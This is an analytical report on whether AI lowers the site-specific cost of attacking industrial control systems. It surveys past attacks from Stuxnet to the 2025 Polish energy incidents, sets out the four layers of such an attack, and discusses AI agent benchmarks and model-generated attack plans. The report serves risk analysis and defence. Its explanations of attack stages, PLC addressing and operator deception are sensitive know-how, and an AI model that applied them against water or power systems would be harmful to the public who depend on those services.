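# Are AI-Enabled Attacks on Industrial Control Systems Bespoke or Generalisable?

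## What is an industrial control system, and what does an attack on one involve?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of a plant's computing that runs the physical process, such as treating drinking water or distributing electricity. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the general name for computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST, the US government's standards agency, also counts building automation and transport systems as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the standard American reference on protecting these systems. Unlike programs on office computers, which handle information, a program in OT can open a valve or start a motor.

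Attacks on these systems have usually needed long preparation for one site, which has limited how many sites an attacker could harm. Equipment, wiring and programs differ from plant to plant, which makes much of what an attacker learns at one useless at the next. An AI model that can read engineering drawings, write code and act over many steps might do in hours what used to take a team months, then repeat it at another site. Or it might speed up only the parts of an attack that were already easy. Either way, such sites are already being attacked. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes a series of attacks on American water systems in August 2026, in which Iran-linked groups are suspected.

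### A small water works

A small town's waterworks might use a pump to lift treated water into a tank on a hill, from which the water runs down to the houses. A sensor in the tank measures the water level. The pump has to run often enough that the tank never empties, and stop before the tank overflows.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) does this job. It is a rugged computer that repeats a short cycle of reading the level, comparing it with a target chosen by engineers, and switching the pump on or off. The level then changes, and the next reading reflects the change. Engineers call this a control loop. It has a sensor, a controller and an actuator, the device that acts on the process (here, the pump). Real loops are often more complicated. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015), a study of attacks on a simulated chemical plant, points out that a plant may have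 to infer a tank's level from the flows in and out, and that loops in a large plant disturb one another in ways that are hard to foresee.

People interact with the loop at two places. An operator watches the level, the pump and the alarms on an operator screen, and can change the target or run the pump by hand. An engineer writes the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, often a laptop, and loads it into the controller. Many sites also keep a historian, a database of past readings.

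The water works also has a separately wired float switch near the rim of the tank. If the water rises too far, the switch cuts power to the pump, whatever the PLC commands. The switch is a simple safety system, meaning separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when normal control fails. Refineries and chemical plants have more elaborate ones, with their own sensors, logic and valves. Safety systems were traditionally entirely separate from the control system, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate.

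Office computers handle email, billing and maintenance records. Early OT had almost no connection to them. It ran on specialised hardware, and its devices communicated using proprietary protocols, the rules that set the format of each message. Later, managers wanted production figures at their desks, contractors wanted to fix faults remotely, and cheap standard networking replaced the older kind. So the historian at the water works now sends daily volumes to the office, and the firm that programmed the PLC logs in from another town. An attacker can use the same connections. Old weaknesses also last longer in OT than in office IT, because OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for IT, and operators have to plan an outage for updates days or weeks ahead.

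Some sites leave a controller or operator screen reachable from the public internet, so an attacker doesn't have to go through the office network. Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has warned of a significant increase in attackers targeting the water sector's PLCs and urged the sector to take exposed ones offline.

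### Four layers of an attack

An attacker who wants to make a tank overflow has four layers of work to do: reaching the network, communicating with the controller, understanding the process, and producing and sustaining a physical effect. A physical effect is a change in the real process, not just access to a computer or a command that a controller accepts. Other writers divide the sequence differently. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), the model that most later work refers to, has two stages: an intrusion much like any other, then the development and testing of an attack tailored to one particular ICS. Krotofil and colleagues describe five stages. In both accounts, the skills an attacker needs change partway through.

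Reaching the network takes ordinary hacking. The attacker needs a stolen password, a flaw in a remote-access service or an employee who opens a malicious attachment, and none of this depends on what the plant makes. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), a paper on how attackers economise on effort, describes control-centre computers as typically regular Windows machines, open to "commodified" attacks, which are ready-made and work on many victims. In its simulation of an industrial attack, the paper assumes that this step always succeeds. That assumption is too generous to the attacker at a site that properly separates its office and plant networks, but it fairly reflects how little of the work is specific to the site.

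To communicate with a PLC, an attacker must send messages it will accept, which requires knowing its make and the protocol it uses. That knowledge carries over to every site with the same equipment, but not to another manufacturer's equipment. The attacker often doesn't need to break encryption or obtain a password, since many older devices lack one or the other. The harder part is knowing what a message will do. Each sensor reading and pump command has an address inside the PLC, and the engineers who built the site chose those addresses, so a valid message that starts a pump at one water works might do nothing at another.

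Understanding the process requires a lot of site-specific knowledge, which is everything an attacker must know about one plant's equipment, wiring, control program and process. In 2017 Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for this understanding in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, and tried to acquire it on a small testbed of real industrial equipment. No single device gave them all the information they needed. The engineer's own copy of the control program had titles and comments and was fairly easy to follow, but a copy taken directly from the PLC could contain only addresses, which made it extremely hard to interpret without other records. They count matching addresses and names to physical equipment among an attacker's most time-consuming tasks.

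The kinds of record that help an attacker are well known. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) lists the control program, the operator screens, the historian and the plant's piping and instrument diagrams, each of which gives a different view of the same system. Many of these records are kept outside the plant. Assante and Lee warn that a good deal of process information sits in office networks and with suppliers, where an ordinary intrusion can reach it. The general engineering is common to all sites (tanks fill and drain by the same physics), and so are the kinds of document, but the contents of those documents differ from site to site. At the water works, an attacker would have to find out which output drives the pump, how fast the town empties the tank, whether there is an overflow pipe, and that someone once fitted a float switch.

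Attackers seem to be putting more effort into this layer. Dragos, which sells security monitoring to industrial firms, reports in its *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) that during 2025 intruders went beyond holding access for later use and began mapping control loops. According to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, they do this by finding the engineering workstations and copying configuration and alarm files, so they no longer have to guess how a process behaves. A person or a tool still has to interpret those files.

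The last step is to cause the physical effect. As Krotofil and colleagues put it, "Breaking into a system is not the same as breaking a system." The effect has to persist despite the controller's corrections, the safety equipment and intervention by staff. Suppose an attacker switches on the pump while the tank is full. The PLC may switch the pump off again on its next cycle. If it doesn't, the float switch cuts the power, and if the float switch has seized up, an operator may notice the alarm, drive to the site and take over by hand. Krotofil and colleagues expect that a blind attempt to overheat a tank in a chemical plant would probably just set off the emergency shutdown and the relief valves.

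Doing better takes knowledge of timing and side effects. No drawing contains all of it, so the attacker has to learn some by watching or disturbing the live process, which gives the defenders a chance to notice. An attacker who wants the effect to last must also mislead the people monitoring the plant, because, as Green and colleagues observe, deleting log files does not hide a misbehaving plant. The attacker therefore has to understand the operator screens and the historian too. Assante and Lee expect serious attackers to test on similar or identical equipment first, and perhaps to buy it. Very little of this work carries over to another plant unless the two are nearly identical.

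The number of steps in an attack should not reassure defenders too much. Dragos finds that most industrial compromises become visible only after something in the process behaves abnormally, by which time the attacker has completed most of the steps.

### Crude disruption and precise damage

Not every attacker needs all four layers. Crude disruption means stopping or upsetting whatever is there, with little control over the result. Precise damage means reliably causing a chosen effect on chosen equipment. On Assante and Lee's scale of difficulty, denying service is much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, and keeping the ability to strike again is harder still.

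Two intrusions by the same group, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, show the difference between gaining access to controls and being able to do major damage with them. Its hackers got into the controls of water storage tanks in Muleshoe and Abernathy, two towns in Texas, and the US Treasury put the loss at tens of thousands of gallons of water. CNN (2024) reported that officials were alarmed by how easy the group's hacks had been. The hackers had logged in to industrial software that was supposed to be separate from the public internet. The group also gained control of alarms and tank pumps at an American energy company but did no major damage, which the Treasury, as quoted by SecurityWeek, attributed to a "lack of technical sophistication".

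Pro-Russia hacktivists usually look for exposed operator screens with weak passwords and change whatever the screen lets them change, according to *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a December 2025 advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and their partners. They frequently misunderstand the process and cannot predict what their changes will do. Most often, the operators temporarily lose their view of the plant and have to run it by hand. Even a minor attack can leave the victim paying for downtime and for a programmer to restore the controller. Some attacks have caused physical damage. None had injured anyone by the time of the advisory, but an attacker who changes settings at random may still hit a dangerous one.

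So crude disruption already spreads from site to site, and did so without AI. It is much less clear whether AI makes precise damage spread in the same way, because that depends on the two layers where site-specific knowledge matters most.

### Bespoke, generalisable and the scale between them

A bespoke attack is one whose main work the attacker must redo for each new target. A generalisable attack is one whose method, tool or agent works on new targets with little further effort. These are the ends of a scale, and the measure along it is adaptation cost: the time, money and expertise needed to make an attack work on one more target. If the first site costs *F* and each further site costs *a*, then *n* sites cost

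*F* + (*n* − 1) × *a*.

Suppose the first attack takes a team a year. If every further site also takes a year, ten sites take ten years, and few attackers would try. If each further site takes a week, ten sites take about fourteen months. Time spent on failed attempts also counts towards *a*. If a tool takes a day to set up for each new plant but works at only one plant in ten, each success takes ten days on average.

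An attack can be more bespoke at one layer than at another. Its method of entering the network may work almost anywhere, while its last step works at only one plant. Stuxnet, malware that researchers uncovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It could spread across ordinary Windows computers, but its destructive part was almost purely bespoke.

Whether an attack generalises also depends on what is supposed to carry over, which could be a piece of code. In *Understanding ICS Malware*, a paper for Dragos, Wylie (2025) reserves the term "ICS malware" for malicious software that has industrial functions, such as using an industrial protocol or altering a PLC's program, and that can do harm in an OT environment. He counts only nine known examples. Such code can run wherever the right equipment is present, but Wylie adds that the harmful effects vary by site and industry,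 so code that runs as intended at a second plant may still not have any effect the attacker wanted.

An attack method can carry over from one target to another without special code. The hacktivists' routine against exposed operator screens takes few resources and is easy to copy, and the agencies expect more groups to adopt it. It generalises because it requires so little knowledge of the industrial process, which also makes its results erratic.

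The newest candidate is an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps, adjusting to what it observes. An agent might start at a plant with no prepared attack and work out the controller, the addresses and the process there. Even though it would repeat the main work at every site, the attack would be generalisable on the measure used here if that work took an hour and cost a few dollars, because the adaptation cost would be tiny. The sites would need nothing in common except that the agent could understand them.

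One can check which equipment code runs on, but the only real test of an agent is to try it on unfamiliar plants and see how far down the four layers it gets. *PLCBench* (2026) scores AI agents this way as they try to turn access to a PLC into lasting physical impact. It gives separate marks for discovering the controller, reading from it, writing to it, and further steps up to lasting impact. An agent can therefore earn full marks for controlling the PLC and none for harming the process.

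## How much did earlier industrial attacks carry over from one target to the next?

Before AI agents, attackers who wanted to hit a second plant could reuse code, methods and knowledge from the first. The eight cases considered here occurred between 2007 and 2025 and range from malware for a single uranium plant to the sabotage of some 30 wind and solar farms in one day. Attackers mostly reused ways of entering networks and communicating with controllers. Their knowledge of a plant's industrial process rarely carried over, and those who reached many sites mostly did so without such knowledge.

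### Stuxnet, made for one plant

Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, fragile machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), which analyses the code alongside Iranian television footage of the plant, showed that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while operators watched a replay of normal readings. The later one, which appeared in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors.

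The pressure attack depended on a protection system peculiar to Natanz. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that its engineers had added the system to isolate broken ones and release excess gas, and the attackers took it over. Langner concludes that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working set of the same centrifuges with real uranium gas inside, because empty ones respond differently. Iran later changed how many centrifuges and stages each group contained, which would have made the attack useless even at Natanz.

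Stuxnet's developers chose a different control system in the same plant for their second attack and had to write new code for it. They also gave the malware new ways to spread between Windows computers. Contractors' laptops then carried it far beyond Iran, to roughly 100,000 computers.

It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than their usual failure rate would explain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) identifies Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected.

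Analysts also disagree about what Stuxnet left for others to use. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report on a later attack, others could copy the techniques, but repurposing the malware itself was not realistic. Langner thought the techniques were the main concern. Stuxnet had shown how to take over a controller while its normal program kept running and how to feed operators false readings, and neither technique is specific to uranium enrichment. He expected later attackers to target common types of plant and accept cruder results: "Attack sophistication and reliability can be traded for scalability." He also expected someone to package the techniques into tools that less skilled people could use.

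### Industroyer and the power grid

In December 2015 attackers cut power to more than 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian utilities for up to six hours. Dragos describes how they studied the companies' operations and then disconnected substations by hand, using the companies' own control software. A year later a group with ties to the same attackers tried again in Kyiv, using malware that automated the switching. ESET, which first analysed the malware, named it Industroyer.

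Industroyer had a common launcher and separate modules for four protocols that grid equipment uses. Most of the modules also needed a configuration file listing what to switch at the particular substation. The attackers could reuse the launcher and modules unchanged at another site, but they had to write a new list each time. The method of causing damage was also fairly easy to reuse, because opening a circuit breaker stops the current at any substation, and the attackers could write that process knowledge into code once. The attack on Iran's centrifuges could not have relied on such a simple action.

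Dragos therefore thought that attackers could redeploy Industroyer immediately in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia, and in North America after adding one more protocol. It expected outages of hours or perhaps a few days, even if attackers hit several sites at once. ESET went further, warning in *Industroyer* (2017), on its news site WeLiveSecurity, that attackers "could adapt the malware to any environment". Dragos disagreed about other industries. It argued that new protocol modules would not be enough there, because the attackers had never shown that they understood any process besides the grid. Dragos looks right so far, since no public case shows Industroyer working outside the electricity sector.

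The preparation took far longer than the blackout. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructed the timeline from logs and other traces. The attackers may have sent their first malicious emails in January 2016, and they were in the office network by October at the latest. They reached the control network at the start of December and caused the blackout on 17 December. They mostly used stolen passwords and ordinary Windows tools, techniques that Slowik thought even a junior security tester would recognise.

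For this effort, the attackers hit one substation. Part of Kyiv lost power for an hour, according to ITWeb's *ESET researchers discover the biggest threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet* (2017). Dragos later concluded that the attackers meant the blackout as a first step, after which they would disable protective equipment and open the way to physical destruction. The reusable part of Industroyer worked, but the module for disabling protective equipment failed because of a programming mistake. It reversed the network addresses of its targets, so its messages went to the wrong places. Slowik notes that the attackers could not correct this on the spot because the addresses were fixed in the code.

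In April 2022, early in Russia's full-scale invasion, the group used a new version of its code, Industroyer2. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2023) describes an attempt to black out eight high-voltage substations belonging to one regional company. The attackers reused the breaker-opening component from 2016 but had to learn the network addresses and equipment values at the eight substations. They were in the company's systems for at least 51 days. Ukrainian defenders stopped the attack before it caused an outage that could have affected more than two million people.

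Dividing 51 days evenly among eight substations gives an adaptation time of about six days each. This is a rough estimate because the true time may be longer, the substations shared an owner, and nobody has published how many people worked on the attack. But the attackers clearly still had to do reconnaissance, even with working code from six years earlier.

### Triton and Pipedream

The Triton malware attacked the safety system at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), which calls the malware HatMan, describes two parts. One ran on an ordinary computer and communicated with the safety controller. The other was loaded onto the controller and let the attackers read and change its memory. Many industries use the same controllers, so both parts could be useful against other targets, although each safety controller guards against the hazards of its own process.

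The attackers seem to have understood the controller better than they could manage the plant, where the known physical effect was a safe shutdown. Wylie reports that they loaded several versions of the malware during the intrusion and that it probably caused multiple shutdowns. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, by Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, describes the shutdown as inadvertent. The *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the controller stopped the process safely when a check on its code failed, and the subsequent investigation uncovered the malware.

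Miller and colleagues later found the same attackers inside a second industrial facility. Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn* reports that the attackers spent almost a year in the target's networks before reaching the safety system's engineering workstation, though accounts differ on whether this was the first victim or the second. The researchers said that industrial attacks usually take years because attackers have to learn the process and build tools for it. The attackers reused at least some of their methods at the second facility, but no public evidence shows that they caused a physical effect there.

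Pipedream, also called Incontroller, is the closest match to the toolkit that Langner predicted. Researchers and government agencies disclosed it in 2022, before any known use against a plant. Wylie describes one part in which the base program contains the code for communicating with controllers, and plug-ins supply the attacks, including one that makes a controller stop responding. An attacker can add a new plug-in without rewriting the rest. But the toolkit doesn't include information about any particular plant, and since no victim is known, nobody can say how much work it would have taken to adapt it to one.

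### Wide campaigns with little process knowledge

The Dragonfly espionage operation of the early 2010s reached more industrial sites than any other campaign, but it caused no physical effect. Its malware, Havex, reached an estimated 2,000 or more sites, many of them in electricity and petrochemicals. According to Dragos, Havex mapped the devices on each network using a protocol that many industries use to translate between different makes of equipment. An attacker would want this information before designing an attack for one of those sites, and the intruders could already collect it from many sites.

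In late 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, including at least 34 in the US water sector. The controllers were reachable from the internet and had default passwords or none, so the same method worked on all of them. In most cases the hackers left an anti-Israel message on the screen. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, staff had to run a pumping station by hand, and a rural water scheme in the west of Ireland lost its supply for about two days. The hackers did much the same thing in both places, but the outcome depended on what each controller was running.

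Wylie reports that attackers used the FrostyGoop malware in an operation that disrupted heating to hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine. The buildings all belonged to one heating company's network, so the attack had a single target despite its wide effects. It took place in Lviv in January 2024, in freezing weather, though the intruders may have entered the network the previous April. The malware uses a very common industrial protocol, so it could communicate with equipment at a great many other sites, though not necessarily to the same effect.

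The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 separate wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team. Every farm had an internet-facing remote-access device that accepted a password without multi-factor authentication. Companies in the sector often reuse passwords between sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to many farms. Much of the equipment inside still had default passwords, and the attackers seem to have automated at least part of the destruction.

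The attackers damaged the devices that linked the farms to the grid operators, so the operators lost remote control, but the farms kept generating power. Small local differences stopped parts of the attack. Where an operator computer had a different administrator password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the machine undamaged. When the attack failed on one device in a network segment, it did not move on to the next device.

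The same campaign included two heat and power plants, and longer preparation led to a smaller result at the larger one, which supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been exploring its network as early as March, particularly the industrial systems, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people as in December. When the attackers released malware to destroy the plant's files, security software stopped it.

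The smaller plant supplies about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, explains that the attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that connected both sites to the grid operator. They explored the plant for about a week, then stopped several of its controllers. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attackers also disabled the plant's communication devices in the same way as at the farms, evidently with an automated routine. They failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they had not finished their reconnaissance.

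The attacks in Poland probably involved some AI. At a manufacturing company hit on the same day, CERT Polska found a file-destroying script with one function that a language model had probably written. The function contained nonsensical comments and was slower than overwriting the whole file. It was for ordinary computer files, so it did not help the attackers with an industrial process.

### What carried over at each layer

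The table sets the cases against the four layers of an attack, with the two kinds of Polish site on separate rows.

| Case and known reach | Reaching the network | Communicating with the controller | Understanding the process | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2007–2010: one plant | Later version spread widely between Windows computers | Code for particular controllers; techniques reusable | Made for Natanz; needed a realistic test copy | May have broken about 1,000 centrifuges |
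| Industroyer, 2016: one substation | Ordinary methods, over 2 to 11 months | Reusable modules for four protocols | Breaker-opening logic reusable; target list local | Part of Kyiv without power for an hour |
| Triton, 2017: one plant, plus an intrusion at a second | Custom and common tools; almost a year at one victim | Reusable on the same make of safety controller | Specific to each plant | Unintended safe shutdowns |
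| Industroyer2, 2022: eight substations | Entry method unknown; at least 51 days inside | Component reused from 2016 | New details for eight substations | None; defenders stopped it |
| Pipedream, 2022: no known victim | No known use | Shared base with plug-ins | None supplied for any plant | None |
| Unitronics, 2023: at least 75 devices | Controllers open to the internet | Default or missing passwords | Little or none | Mostly defaced screens; some lost water service |
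| FrostyGoop, 2024: one heating company | Possibly nine months inside | Reusable wherever equipment uses the protocol | Extent unclear | Heating disrupted in hundreds of buildings |
| Poland, 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | Same weakness at every farm | Default passwords; partly automated | Little | Remote control lost; generation unaffected |
| Poland, 2025: smaller heat plant | Through a network shared with a wind farm | Default password on the way in; some steps automated | About a week of reconnaissance | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly |

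The communication layer carried over best. Attackers reused Industroyer's communication component in a second operation six years later, and Pipedream was designed for reuse from the beginning. Precise damage carried over least. Stuxnet is the only case here in which attackers may have achieved it, and that was at one plant. The attempt on Kyiv's protective equipment failed, and Triton caused shutdowns the attackers hadn't intended. There is no public record of anyone repeating a precise attack at a different plant.

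Some physical effects, though, do not need months of study. Opening breakers and stopping controllers are crude acts that still affect the real process, and an attacker only has to learn them once. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers stopped a turbine within a week, which suggests that site-specific knowledge is not always a high barrier. They did not keep the turbine stopped or damage it, but they may never have tried.

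Experience may also have carried over between these attacks without showing in the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* attributes the Polish campaign to Sandworm, the group behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout. If so, the attackers had ten years of practice on power systems. CERT Polska instead found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a different Russian group, Static Tundra. If that group was responsible, a second team had learned to attack power systems.

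### What the public record leaves out

This evidence comes from very few cases. Wylie's list of nine known pieces of ICS malware covers fifteen years, and it leaves out attackers who use a plant's own software or a default password. Some attacks probably never enter the record. The attack on the smaller Polish plant was nearly missed because maintenance was under way that morning and the company first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack only because it knew about the other incidents, and by then the recovery work had erased the controllers' logs. Somebody submitted a sample of Stuxnet's first version to a virus-scanning service in 2007, and Langner notes that six years passed before anyone identified it as malware.

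Missing successes like these would make precise attacks look rarer than they are, since an attack that resembles a breakdown is easier to overlook. But missing failures may make learning a process look easier than it usually is, because an intruder who copies a plant's drawings, can't make sense of them and leaves will appear in no list of industrial attacks. The size of either bias is unknown. Small victims probably also report less than large ones, and many published analyses come from companies that sell protection, which have some reason to stress how far a tool could spread.

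Attackers' restraint is harder to allow for. Langner argues that Stuxnet's developers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out slowly, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own machines. He estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who didn't mind being caught could have done damage for much less, so Stuxnet is a poor guide to the minimum cost of a precise attack. The Polish wind farms raise a similar doubt. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. They may have left the turbines alone because they didn't know how to stop them, or because it wasn't worth the trouble.

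However, restraint can't explain everything. The Kyiv attackers tried to disable protective equipment but got the addresses wrong. Triton's operators wanted to remain in a safety system but set it off. In both cases a well-resourced team had prepared for months or longer, which suggests that the later layers were themselves difficult.

Langner's forecast is further but ambiguous evidence. He argued in 2013 that copycats would not need a state's resources to hit many ordinary plants. Twelve years later, toolkits existed and crude campaigns had spread, but no public case showed precise damage across many sites. Perhaps learning how each plant worked took too much effort. Or perhaps few people capable of such attacks wanted to carry them out, since governments tend to have particular targets in mind and criminals can make money by attacking office computers.

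Preparation times aren't enough to judge how much carried over between attacks, because they measure how long attackers were present, not how much work they did. In Kyiv, Slowik found that the attackers created new accounts within about a minute on 1 December 2016, followed by little activity until 12 December. They may have spent those days studying the substation, or waiting for a date that someone else had chosen. An AI model could shorten the time spent studying but not the time spent waiting, and for most of these attacks nobody has published enough to distinguish the two.

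## Why does knowledge of one plant rarely work at another?

How engineers build plants is better evidence than preparation times, and it mostly supports the view that attacks are bespoke. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a 2020 report by Cary and Cebul for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of a hypothetical company that makes the same product by the same process in two factories. The control systems may still be very different, because engineers have to design around differences in floor layouts, local regulations and makes of machinery. Cary and Cebul call this variety a natural barrier to repeating an attack.

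### Where the differences come from

Most plants mix old and new equipment because operators replace it piece by piece. An old pump drive may take commands from a newer PLC, which sends its readings to a newer screen. Where two devices can't exchange data, engineers find a workaround. Green and colleagues had seen sites run extra wires from sensors straight to a telemetry unit, the device that reports to remote staff, because the unit couldn't get the readings from the PLC. At such a site, an attacker who falsifies a sensor reading inside the PLC doesn't fool the remote staff, because their reading comes straight from the sensor. An attacker who had only studied a plant without the extra wires would have no reason to look for them.

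Controllers from different manufacturers also communicate differently. *PLCBench* points out that the same pump command may be a named item in one make of PLC and a numbered memory location in another. Even models from the same manufacturer differ. In September 2026 the security company Forescout described using AI to adapt an attack program from one PLC model to another by the same maker. The final stage alone took eight and a half hours and about $536 in AI fees, and the researchers had to steer the AI out of dead ends and correct its false leads. When they tried to extend the program, they left the controller unusable.

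Besides its address, a value in a controller often has a readable label such as "Valve 2", which usually follows the site's own conventions. Plant drawings also vary with the standard the site follows and the engineers' personal preferences, according to Green and colleagues. An operator screen may rescale a raw value from the PLC before displaying it, so an attacker who finds a large whole number in the controller's memory can't tell from the number alone whether a tank is half full or nearly empty.

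The control program may be the part most specific to each plant. Given the same pump and tank, one engineer might program the pump to start when the tank level is low and stop when it is high, while another might fill the tank overnight, when electricity is cheaper. Either might add a condition after a fault that nobody else remembers. Many programs also have manual and automatic modes, and the mode determines which commands take effect.

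Even plants with matching programs run different processes, because no two towns have quite the same pipes, tanks and demand for water. Their protections differ too, and some can't be reached by any network attack. Cary and Cebul give the example of a mechanical relief valve on a pipeline, which opens under pressure whatever the computers do. Green and colleagues' testbed has check valves, which let water flow in only one direction and so rule out some ways of moving it. Such devices appear in the plant's drawings but often not in the control program.

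Finally, an attacker can't easily predict what operators and others will notice. Green and colleagues describe operator screens that range from a single panel used a few times a week to large workstations that staff watch day and night. At some sites, staff also walk round to check the equipment. Neighbours may hear a damaged pump, and customers may complain about the taste of the water.

All this supports the traditional view of industrial attacks. Dragos' *The Complex World of Offensive ICS Operations* describes them as taking years, money, research and usually several teams. Dragos notes that one reason for separate teams in the United States is legal, because gathering intelligence and causing damage come under different authorities. AI would not remove that legal division, which does not apply to criminal gangs.

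### The same controller at two water works

Suppose an attacker has spent months studying the water works described earlier, in a town we'll call Alder. The attacker knows the address of Alder's pump command and can make the pump run when it shouldn't. Another town, Birch, has a PLC of the same model. The attacker gains access to it and sends the message that worked at Alder. Birch's PLC accepts the message and confirms that it has stored the new value.

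The message may have no further effect. Birch's engineer may have put the pump command at a different address and used this one for something unrelated, such as a count of how many times the pump has started. The PLC has carried out the instruction in the message, but the part of the program that runs the pump never reads that value.

Even if both engineers chose the same address, the value stored there may have a different role at each plant. Alder's program reads it as a request from the operator screen and acts on it. Birch's program recalculates the value from the tank level on every cycle, so it overwrites the attacker's value almost at once, perhaps before the motor has properly started.

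Even if the command persists and the pump runs, the control loop may cancel the result. Birch might have two pumps and a program that keeps the tank level steady by changing the speed of one of them. If the attacker starts the other pump, the extra water raises the sensor reading, the program slows the first pump, and the level returns to its target. The attacker has caused a physical effect, because an extra pump is running, but the tank is no fuller.

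Without any correction, the two tanks would still behave differently. If water flows in faster than it flows out, the time until a tank overflows is

time = free space ÷ (inflow − outflow).

If Alder's tank has 60 cubic metres of free space and gains 30 cubic metres an hour with the pump running, it overflows in two hours. If Birch's tank has 600 cubic metres free and gains 10 an hour, it takes 60 hours, and somebody will probably notice before then. On a hot day Birch may use more water than the pump can deliver, so the level will fall even with the pump at full power. If Birch's tank fills, an overflow pipe may carry the surplus safely to a stream.

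An accepted command therefore shows how the controller responded, but not how the process did. In its instructions to AI agents, *PLCBench* states that reading a value back can confirm that the PLC stored it, but only feedback from the process can show a physical effect. In 137 runs, an agent changed a value that the process used, but 62 of those runs still fell short of the intended lasting effect. An attacker at Birch who sees only the PLC's confirmation can't tell whether anything went wrong, or which of these things it was.

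The attacker learned how the controller works during the months at Alder, and that knowledge still helps at Birch. Most of what the attacker still needs is information about Birch itself, so the effort needed to adapt the attack depends on how quickly a person or an AI system can collect it.

### The CSET argument about machine learning

In 2020, Cary and Cebul considered how machine learning might lower that cost. They concluded that it "will make the good attackers better" but would not improve the operations of less sophisticated ones.

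They expected the main benefit to be in planning. An attacker who had copied the readings in a plant's historian could train a model to predict how the plant would respond to different settings, then rehearse on the model. They describe researchers doing this for a water treatment testbed. A second algorithm tried random combinations of settings on the trained model and found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow. Further tests showed that the attacks could also work on the real testbed, although it lacked the mechanical protection that might have stopped them at a working plant.

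Cary and Cebul thought machine learning would benefit only states that could already attack industrial systems. Attackers would still have to get the data out of the plant, write code for proprietary protocols and put that code in the right places on the network. They would need expertise in machine learning as well as in industrial systems.

More simply, this kind of AI would not spread attacks widely because a model trained on Alder's historian describes only Alder. To attack Birch, the attacker has to steal Birch's data and train another model. Records of normal operation also contain few examples of a plant being pushed towards failure, where the attacker most needs accurate predictions. Stuxnet's developers apparently rehearsed on real centrifuges for much the same reason.

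The argument fitted the machine learning of its time, but AI agents cast doubt on several of its assumptions, including that people have to write the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that attackers are already using AI to generate scripts against Siemens controllers.

Cary and Cebul also assumed that the industrial expertise had to come from people. The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out complete attack plans. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also classed as frontier models managed only 18% to 32%, so this expertise is not yet common to all advanced AI. Nobody carried out the plans on a physical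 process. Security experts interviewed by Alspach (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* also think AI is lowering a barrier of specialised knowledge that used to discourage hackers, though this is industry opinion rather than measurement.

A general-purpose model can interpret a plant's drawings and control programs without first training on that plant's data, contrary to a third assumption. It already contains a great deal of information about pumps, controllers and protocols. It still needs Birch's documents or access to Birch's network, but nobody has to build a new model for Birch.

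Forescout's experience supports CSET's claim that unskilled attackers gain little. Its researchers were specialists, so they recognised the AI's false leads, which a beginner might have followed. However, theirs was a low-level attack on a controller's own software. Many industrial attacks don't need one, because the controller will accept commands from anyone who can reach it. CSET's claim is now doubtful for those attacks, though plants still vary as much as they did in 2020.

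### How much do plants have in common?

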